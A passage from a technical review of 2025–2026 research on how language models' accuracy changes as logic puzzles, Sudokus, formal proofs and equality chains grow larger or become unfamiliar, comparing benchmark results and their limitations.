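These declines match the results for ScaleLogic and the Lattice Deduction Transformer, where accuracy also fell as the test puzzles moved further beyond the training range. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers on complete step-by-step solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Success depended heavily on the puzzle's structure and much less on the model's size.

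In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues also investigated why models fail on larger problems. They examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, a problem with a standard procedure that takes more steps as the matrix grows. Calculations made up about 65% of the reasoning text at level 1 but below 40% at level 7, where guesses about the final answer had replaced many of them. The calculations R1 did carry out were more accurate at the higher levels.

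Accumulated arithmetic errors therefore don't fully explain these failures. R1 also increasingly stopped following the procedure, much as models did on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Training that rewards models for finishing long calculations might correct this. R1 dates from January 2025, so its behavior may not be typical of current models.

### "Boule or Baguette?"

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares models that write out their reasoning with models that answer immediately. It introduces PITA, a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Each statement comes with a Lean proof that it is true or false. For example, "if p then p" is always true, but "if p then q" is not.

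Tong and colleagues varied the depth and breadth of the problems. Depth is the number of steps in the proof, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. The title compares broad, shallow problems to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

| Group | Statements | Shape | Did better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any statement in propositional logic | Broad, fairly shallow | Written reasoning |
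| Imply | Only "if ... then" | Broad, fairly shallow | Written reasoning |
| Or | Whether a known claim appears in a list of alternatives | Narrowest | Immediate answers |
| Pigeonhole | Whether a number of pigeons can each have their own hole | Narrow, deepest | Immediate answers |

The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on statements with proofs up to the median length in each group, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. They trained one copy of each model to write the proof before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. On the pigeonhole problems, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored up to 50 percentage points higher when it gave only the verdict than when it wrote the proof first.

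This is surprising, because theory suggests that written steps should help most on problems that require many of them. The models that wrote proofs called fewer true statements false or false statements true. They failed on the deep problems mainly because they often kept writing and never reached a verdict.

To study a possible cause, Tong and colleagues built a simpler task in which a small transformer had to decide whether one symbol led to another in a set of separate chains. Doubling the network's width let a model that answered immediately learn chains twice as long, but a model that first listed the whole chain could learn chains only about 1.4 times (√2) as long. A longer chain means a longer list, which makes the one relevant symbol harder to pick out. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes this as long reasoning diluting the information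 the model needs.

Writing out the chain also helped with symbols that were further apart than any pair in training. On these, the listing model's accuracy stayed the same as the researchers added more chains. The other model's accuracy fell in proportion to the square of the number of chains, probably because it had learned shortcuts that worked only for the training pairs.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation, that models fail because they have seen too little backtracking. The training proofs came from a search program and included its dead ends, yet the models still did badly on longer proofs. The results fit better with the idea that transformers become less reliable as the text they generate gets longer.

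Three features of the experiment weaken the conclusion for logic grid puzzles:

- The models learned by imitating fixed proofs. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, which discourages them from writing without end.
- The only possible answers were "true" and "false". A model can get many of these right by relying on superficial patterns, but this is much less likely to produce a complete grid.
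- The largest models had 32 billion parameters, or 7 billion on the pigeonhole problems, and none of them was a leading model by the time of the study.

Large logic grid puzzles are also broad and deep, since there are very many of them and each takes many steps to solve. Tong and colleagues suggest that making long reasoning more reliable is more promising for such problems than skipping it.

### Combined skills and new kinds of problem

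A larger puzzle requires more of the same work, but a different puzzle may require a new combination of skills or a new idea. OMEGA tests these cases separately. To test combinations, Sun and colleagues trained the model on two skills individually and then gave it problems that needed both. To test for new ideas, they chose questions that look like the training questions but are impractical to solve by the same method.

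In one example, the task is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. A solver can work through the cases according to how many c's the word contains. The test question is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases no longer works, but unlimited copies would give 3^n words, and the limit of n − 1 rules out only the three that repeat a single letter, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

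Training greatly improved some individual skills. Accuracy on one geometry task, for example, rose from 13% by nearly 70 points. On most combined problems, though, the model gained about six points or less, and it gained nothing on problems that combined common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On new kinds of problem, accuracy stayed near zero in most tests. In one case, training on ordinary matrix rank problems lowered accuracy on unusual ones by 30 points, from about 70%.

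The programming study found the same weakness on new kinds of problem but much better results on problems that combined familiar kinds. After training on rotating boxes and moving boxes separately, for instance, the model could write simulations that included both. It solved 60–70% of the problems in several such combinations, up from almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer can join two pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new line of reasoning.

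| Test problems | OMEGA (mathematics and logic) | *RL Grokking Recipe* (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of the training problems | Large gains on logic grid puzzles, small ones in geometry | Good on easy problems, poor on hard ones |
| Two skills combined | Little or no gain in most tests | 60–70% on several combinations |
| A new method needed | Near zero in most tests | Near zero |

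The same study has an example of transfer between puzzle types. In the puzzle game Manufactoria, players build a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned it into a text format that no model could have seen before. On one type of puzzle, where the machine has to detect a certain sequence of colours, Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

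They then tried two training sequences that started with the same basic puzzles. One continued with puzzles about recognizing patterns in the tape, and the other with puzzles that treat the colours as digits of a number. The two kinds were about equally hard. The model learned to solve nearly all of the target puzzles after the pattern puzzles, but its accuracy remained low after the number puzzles. Practice on other puzzles can therefore help a lot, but only if those puzzles require a similar method.

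These results support the training explanation in a limited form. Models can learn skills they completely lacked, and the skills carry over to closely related problems. Neither study shows that models can work out a new method when the old one fails. Both trained small models on narrow sets of problems, so they provide little evidence about models that developers train on thousands of different tasks.

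### The same logic in different words

Beyer and Reed's reworded Einstein puzzle comes from Mystery-Zebra, a benchmark of 4,290 puzzles. Of these, 4,250 are new, and the rest are two famous five-house puzzles and 19 variants of each. To make a variant, Beyer and Reed translated the clues into symbols and rewrote them with new words. Some variants replace between one and five of the categories, for example drinks with hobbies. Others keep the categories but change the items, for example yellow to azure.

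DeepSeek-R1, like GPT-4o, relied on the familiar words and did well only when no more than two categories had changed. In partly changed puzzles, it made mistakes only in the changed categories. The logic was equally difficult in the unchanged ones, so R1 had probably memorized the published solution.

Open models did about as badly on the reworded puzzles as on new ones of the same size, so their main problem was that they couldn't solve five-by-five puzzles. The familiar wording of the famous versions had hidden this. To find out whether unfamiliar words also disrupt sound reasoning, researchers would have to reword puzzles that a model can reliably solve without having seen them before.

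On the new puzzles, adding houses lowered accuracy more than adding categories. With two houses, Llama 3.3-70B filled 96% of cells correctly with one category and 85% with seven. With seven houses, where guessing gives 14%, it filled 56% correctly with one category and 19% with seven. Across all models, accuracy correlated at −0.70 with the number of houses and −0.22 with the number of categories, in line with how the search space grows.

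Beyer and Reed also asked models for the position of single items, in the order a person would work them out. All the models got the first two steps right in every version. On the reworded puzzles, accuracy fell from the third step on, although some models did better again near the end, where few positions are left.

Some errors came from misreading the clues. The GPT models sometimes took "to the left" to mean anywhere to the left when it meant directly next door. A symbolic solver wouldn't prevent this mistake.

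Mystery-Zebra is better evidence about the models of early 2025 than about later ones, because Beyer and Reed tested no model known to score above 90% on ZebraLogic. R1 was the only reasoning model in the study, and they did not test it on the new puzzles because it took nearly seven minutes per answer.

### Rules that contradict what a model has learned

A harder test changes the rules themselves. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs in a simple language, along with a complete set of formal rules for running them. One version swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" means subtraction and "−" means addition, and the line x = 5 + 3 sets x to 2. Another version replaces the usual symbols with unfamiliar ones from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

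The models had to predict every variable's value at the end of the program. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, and the table shows results for one of them.

| Model | Usual rules | New symbols | Swapped meanings | Long programs, usual rules | Long programs, swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 | 69 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 55 | 17 |
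| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 86 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, asked to reason first | 77 | 48 | 2 | – | – |

*Per cent of programs with a fully correct result. A dash means that the researchers did not report the model on the long programs.*

Most models did better with new symbols than with familiar symbols given a new meaning, because the usual meaning of a symbol like "+" gets in the way. The models could read the rules, since nearly all of them matched formal rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly. But they had trouble following the rules consistently when these conflicted with familiar usage.

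Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely fell on short programs, which shows that an LLM can follow rules that contradict its training. With the same swap, QwQ-32B's score rose from 7% to 71% when the rules were written in the other notation, which describes each calculation in fewer, larger steps.

Even Gemini's accuracy fell sharply on long programs, which had a median length of about 800 lines, compared with 19 for the short ones. On the long programs, it got 69% right with the usual rules and 39% with the swapped ones. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, a November 2026 news post from a US institute for AI in astronomy, concludes that following supplied rules remains largely unsolved.

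Models still struggled when the task was simpler. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked open coding models only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. The models did especially poorly when the symbols had changed, and they were less accurate on longer and more complex programs.

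Both studies support the case for symbolic solvers, because an interpreter applies whatever rules it is given, without learned habits interfering. They apply less directly to ordinary logic grid puzzles, where words keep their usual meanings. The 11 models in the first study all date from 2025 or earlier, and the large gap between QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that this ability can improve quickly.

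### Puzzles with no solution

Every ZebraLogic puzzle has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognize an unsolvable one. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems from competition mathematics and five types of puzzle, including mazes and number games. A model earned 1 point for solving a problem or correctly reporting that it was unsolvable, and lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable.

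The unsolvable examples were essential. When the researchers kept the penalty but left out these examples, the smaller model caught only 4% of unsolvable problems.

They then tested the models on 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable logic grid puzzles, a type that was not in the training.

| Model | Solvable puzzles solved | Unsolvable puzzles recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.5 | 91.0 |
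| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 48.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 8.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 9.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B after training | 5.3 | 47.3 |

*Per cent.*

The models' ability to recognize unsolvable puzzles seems to have carried over to logic grid puzzles, a type they weren't trained on, but their ability to solve puzzles hardly did. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43% to 69% across the types it was trained on, but by only about seven points on solvable logic grid puzzles. The smaller model's accuracy on those puzzles fell.

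Even the better detection scores need caution. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved almost none of the solvable puzzles, yet it labelled 69% of the unsolvable ones correctly. It probably called many puzzles unsolvable because it couldn't find a solution, not because it had proved that none exists. The scores don't measure how often it also called solvable puzzles unsolvable. An exact solver avoids this problem because it reports no solution only after ruling out every possibility.

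Peng and colleagues show that practising a few hundred problems of other kinds does little to improve a small model at logic grid puzzles. OMEGA's model, by contrast, improved greatly after practising logic grid puzzles. DeepSeek V3.2, a large model with broad training, did well on both halves of the test. The other two large models did much worse on the solvable half, though GPT-5.1 was running at a low reasoning setting.

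## How the strongest models of 2026 do as problems grow

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 94.5% on solvable logic grid puzzles, which suggests that small, narrowly trained models are a poor guide to what leading models can do. Three studies from 2026 tested commercial models on harder or larger problems: Sudokus and mazes, formal proofs, and long lists of equations. None used logic grid puzzles or included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, but their tasks also require long deductions and careful bookkeeping. Newer models solved much harder problems than older ones, but accuracy still fell when the problems became hard enough.

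### Sudoku-Extreme in April and October

Davis and colleagues tested their small Lattice Deduction Transformer on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudokus. A typical puzzle has about 56 blank cells out of 81 and needs a long chain of deductions. In April 2026, they also gave 200 of the puzzles to each of three leading LLMs: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of the three solved any of the puzzles.

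In October they gave 50 puzzles to newer models, which solved about half.

| Model | Solved | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 28,336 | $1.42 | $2.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 | 50,794 | $1.02 | $1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 18,797 | $0.19 | $0.43 |

*Solved puzzles in per cent. The last column divides the cost per puzzle by the share solved.*

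The October models ran at high reasoning effort, with at most 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle. A puzzle counted as unsolved if the model hit either limit or the provider returned an error. With only 50 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points, so Astra's lead over Opus may be due to chance.

In many failures, the model returned no grid. Opus ran out of tokens on 14 puzzles, and provider errors ended 6 of Astra's attempts and 11 of Sol's, after up to 52 minutes. Opus would have reached 82% if a larger output budget had let it solve all 14, so the budget can't explain all of its failures.

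Most of the wrong grids the models returned repeated a digit in a row, column or box. Sol returned 12 such grids, Astra 4 and Opus 3. One pass over the finished grid would have exposed each of these errors, so the models either didn't check their final answers or checked them badly.

The jump from zero to 68% in six months overstates the models' progress if the test conditions also changed, and Davis and colleagues don't report the output budget, time limit or reasoning effort for April. The April models also scored zero on Snowflake Sudoku, a puzzle built from joined hexagons, even though some of the puzzles had extra digits filled in, which makes them easier. The October models solved nearly every Snowflake puzzle with a few thousand tokens. The prompts asked only for the finished grid, so the April models may have answered with little or no reasoning.

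### Snowflake Sudoku and mazes

Davis and colleagues ran the October models on 50 Snowflake puzzles and 50 mazes under the same limits.

| Model | Snowflake solved | Tokens | Maze-Hard solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 3,797 | 26 | 14,319 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2,303 | 26 | 11,906 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 2,447 | 12 | 11,457 |

*Solved puzzles in per cent, and average tokens per puzzle.*

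The Snowflake puzzles have at most 60 cells, but Davis and colleagues kept only those that the two simplest deduction rules cannot finish. A basic solver that uses those rules and guesses when they run out needs three guesses on the median puzzle. The October models can therefore either backtrack a few times or find cleverer deductions that avoid guessing. They struggle with Sudoku-Extreme because it requires much more of this work, since they used 8 to 13 times as many tokens there and still failed on about half the puzzles.

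The Maze-Hard scores are harder to interpret because the prompt asked for a path, but only a shortest path was scored as correct. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid of characters, and the shortest route from start to goal takes at least 110 steps. For each model, between 14 and 21 of the 50 answers reached the goal by a longer route. If those answers had counted, Opus and Astra would have scored at least 54% and Sol at least 40%. In Apple's original Blocks World test, by contrast, the prompt was stricter than the checker.

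Another 16 to 18 answers per model had the wrong shape, nearly always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. A model copying out 900 characters can drop one even if its route is correct. Only a few answers passed through a wall or failed to connect the start to the goal. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the models can't solve mazes, though they show that the models still make mistakes in long, exact output.

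### Sudoku without written steps

Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with 800 million parameters, to write out Sudoku solutions directly. They also trained separate copies on easier puzzles, each on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of blank cells, and tested each copy on 256 new puzzles of the same kind. They made the easier puzzles by erasing random cells from solved grids, which leaves a much easier puzzle than a natural Sudoku with the same number of blanks.

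| Blank cells | One try | Best of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 91.8 |
| 8 | 78.6 | 89.8 |
| 16 | 55.9 | 71.9 |
| 32 | 8.7 | 16.4 |
| Natural puzzles (45 to 64) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Puzzles solved in per cent. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 32 answers was right.*

The single-try scores for 4, 8 and 16 blanks correspond to a success rate of 96% or 97% per blank cell, so up to that point errors seem simply to accumulate. At the same rate, the model would have scored about 31% with 32 blanks (the 16-blank score squared, 0.559²). It scored 8.7%, so the individual cells were also harder.

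This happens because a Sudoku with one blank cell can be solved from the other eight digits in its row, but when many cells are blank, some can be filled only after others. Transformers do this kind of sequential work badly without written steps.

Formatting errors don't explain why the model solved no natural puzzles. By the end of training, 55% of its answers were not strings of 81 digits, but at an earlier stage more than 99% were properly formatted and it still solved none. The model is tiny and saw few examples, so the experiment can't show what a large model could learn to do without written steps.

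### Proofs that a program can check

In a second group of tests, models must give a whole argument instead of a final answer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave 24 models logic problems and a short description of a formal language for writing proofs. A program then checked every step of their proofs.

Proofs are scored in two ways. Strict accuracy counts a proof as correct only if every line follows the language's rules. Instrumented accuracy uses a more lenient checker, which repairs punctuation, ignores small slips such as writing "B and A" for "A and B", and rejects a proof at the first serious error in logic.

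In a typical small error, Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped "p and q and r" as "(p and q) and r", but the proof language groups it as "p and (q and r)". The two are logically equivalent and the rest of the plan was sound, but the strict checker rejected the proof.

In one set of 200 problems, each problem describes a circuit of logic gates whose output differs from what a working circuit would produce, and the model has to prove that at least one gate is faulty. A typical problem has 10 premises and 18 variables. Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured a problem's size by counting the variables and logical operators in its premises and conclusion.

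| Model | Instrumented accuracy | Strict accuracy | As problems grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 44 | Very gentle decline |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 12 | Moderate decline |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 3 | Moderate decline |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 62 | 5 | Steep fall |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 3 | Steep fall, below 40% on the largest |
| o3 | 39 | 6 | Steep fall, below 40% on the largest |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 3 | Steep fall, below 40% on the largest |
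| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 10 | Weak even on small problems |

*Per cent of proofs accepted. The last column describes instrumented accuracy.*

Three successive versions of Google's model scored 36%, 62% and 94%. The first two did much worse as problems grew, but the third showed almost none of this decline. If there is a fixed size at which language models fail on this task, it is larger than the problems tested here. Google doesn't disclose what it changed between versions, so the scores don't show whether training, network size or longer reasoning caused the improvement.

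The strict scores are much lower, and Gemini 3.1 wrote a fully correct proof less than half the time. One mistake can also make the solution to a logic grid puzzle wrong. Part of the gap in scores must come from having to learn an unfamiliar language from the prompt, which a puzzle in plain English doesn't require.

### Hard problems that are not large

Size is only part of what makes a proof hard. On a more difficult set of 300 problems from the same study, Gemini 3.1 solved 72% and GPT-5.2 solved 53%. Both did well on long chains of simple implications, including some of the largest problems in the set. But no model reached 40% on a type of problem that combines many small constraints of the form "at least half of these are true" and "at most half of these are true".

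When these problems are translated into basic logic, no single constraint mentions a total, and a contradiction appears only when many constraints are combined. Larger problems of this type are also hard for many SAT solvers, because their method of reasoning needs very long proofs to count. Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept theirs small enough for conventional theorem provers to find proofs of fewer than 300 steps. The models therefore failed on problems that a program can solve with little work, which is one of the signs that would point to a limit of language models rather than a hard task.

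Many of the failed proofs contained elementary mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". Arkoudas and Batzoglou took 928 faulty steps, one from each failed proof with a logical error, and asked the model that had written each step whether it was valid. All nine models tested this way rejected all of their own faulty steps, and on average they rated the errors as trivial or easy to spot.

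The models had clearly learned the rules they broke. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that this knowledge becomes unstable under the load of writing a proof. Their conclusion would support the idea that models become less reliable as they write more, but the test doesn't establish it. A model that got one simple step in several hundred wrong, no matter how far into the proof, would also recognize almost all of its errors on a second look.

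### Following chains of equations

The simplest of the three tasks uses only one rule and requires no guessing. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between variables and asked whether another pair must also be equal. For example, if a1 = a7 and a7 = a4, then a1 = a4. They varied the number of variables, n, from 2 to 144, and the probability, p, that the list directly links any given pair.

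Lists of medium length are the hardest. With few equations, most variables are unconnected, and with many, almost every pair is linked directly or through one or two others. Errors peaked between p = 1/n and p = ln n/(n − 1), which for 144 variables means roughly 70 to 360 equations. Reasoning models did worst near the lower end, where the chains between variables are longest.

| Model | Highest error rate with 144 variables |
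|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | over 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | about 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | about 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | about 1.0 |

*Per cent of yes-or-no questions answered wrongly, at the value of p where each model did worst. Zheng and colleagues class Gemini 3 Flash as a non-reasoning model.*

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so a rate above 90% must come from a systematic bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning probably answered "no" whenever it couldn't find a short connection between the two variables. Its error rate was 4.4% when they appeared together in one equation, 58% with two steps between them, and about 85% with three.

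The same model with reasoning made almost no mistakes. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failures of non-reasoning models to their architecture, citing as evidence that stating the rules or adding worked examples hardly helped. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a transformer can't follow these chains when it answers immediately but can when it writes out its reasoning first.

DeepSeek-R1's error rate also rose with the length of the chain, from about 0.04% at three steps to 0.78% at seven, a nearly twentyfold increase. Zheng and colleagues describe this as errors accumulating over the chain, but if each step carried the same small risk, the rate at seven steps would be only about 0.09%. Longer chains may make each step less reliable. Another possible explanation is that long chains occur mostly in the sparse lists that are hardest to search, while short ones also occur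 in dense lists, where many routes lead to the right answer.

The decline resumed when the lists grew further. With 200 variables, R1's error rate exceeded 10% at some values of p, although Zheng and colleagues asked only 100 questions at each value. R1 also made more mistakes when it answered ten questions about one list in the same conversation than when each question came with a new list. Zheng and colleagues didn't report results at 200 variables for GPT-5-mini or the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, so the size at which those models begin to fail is unknown.

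### The price in tokens

The newer models' gains depend on long reasoning, which takes more tokens as problems get harder. On Sudoku-Extreme, Opus used an average of about 51,000 tokens (some 38,000 words) per puzzle and solved just over half of them. The 14 attempts that hit the token limit used more than half of the total. On the 36 puzzles it finished, Opus averaged roughly 32,000 tokens, still more than eight times what it needed for a Snowflake puzzle.

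A higher effort setting can lower a score when the output budget stays the same. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tests models on constructing mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points, that are as good as possible by some measure. GPT-6 Astra's overall score rose from 75 at medium effort to 92 at high effort. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 72 to 44, because 32 of its 69 answers at high effort used up the budget of 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, used the most tokens of the models compared but scored below both Astra and Fable at medium effort.

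Tools raised the score more than extra effort did. At high effort, Astra scored 143 with access to code and the web and 92 without them. For puzzles, exact programs are also far cheaper. A SAT solver finishes an ordinary Sudoku in a fraction of a millisecond, while the October models cost between $0.43 and $2.09 in fees per Sudoku-Extreme puzzle solved. Those puzzles are harder than ordinary Sudokus, but that explains only a small part of the difference in cost.
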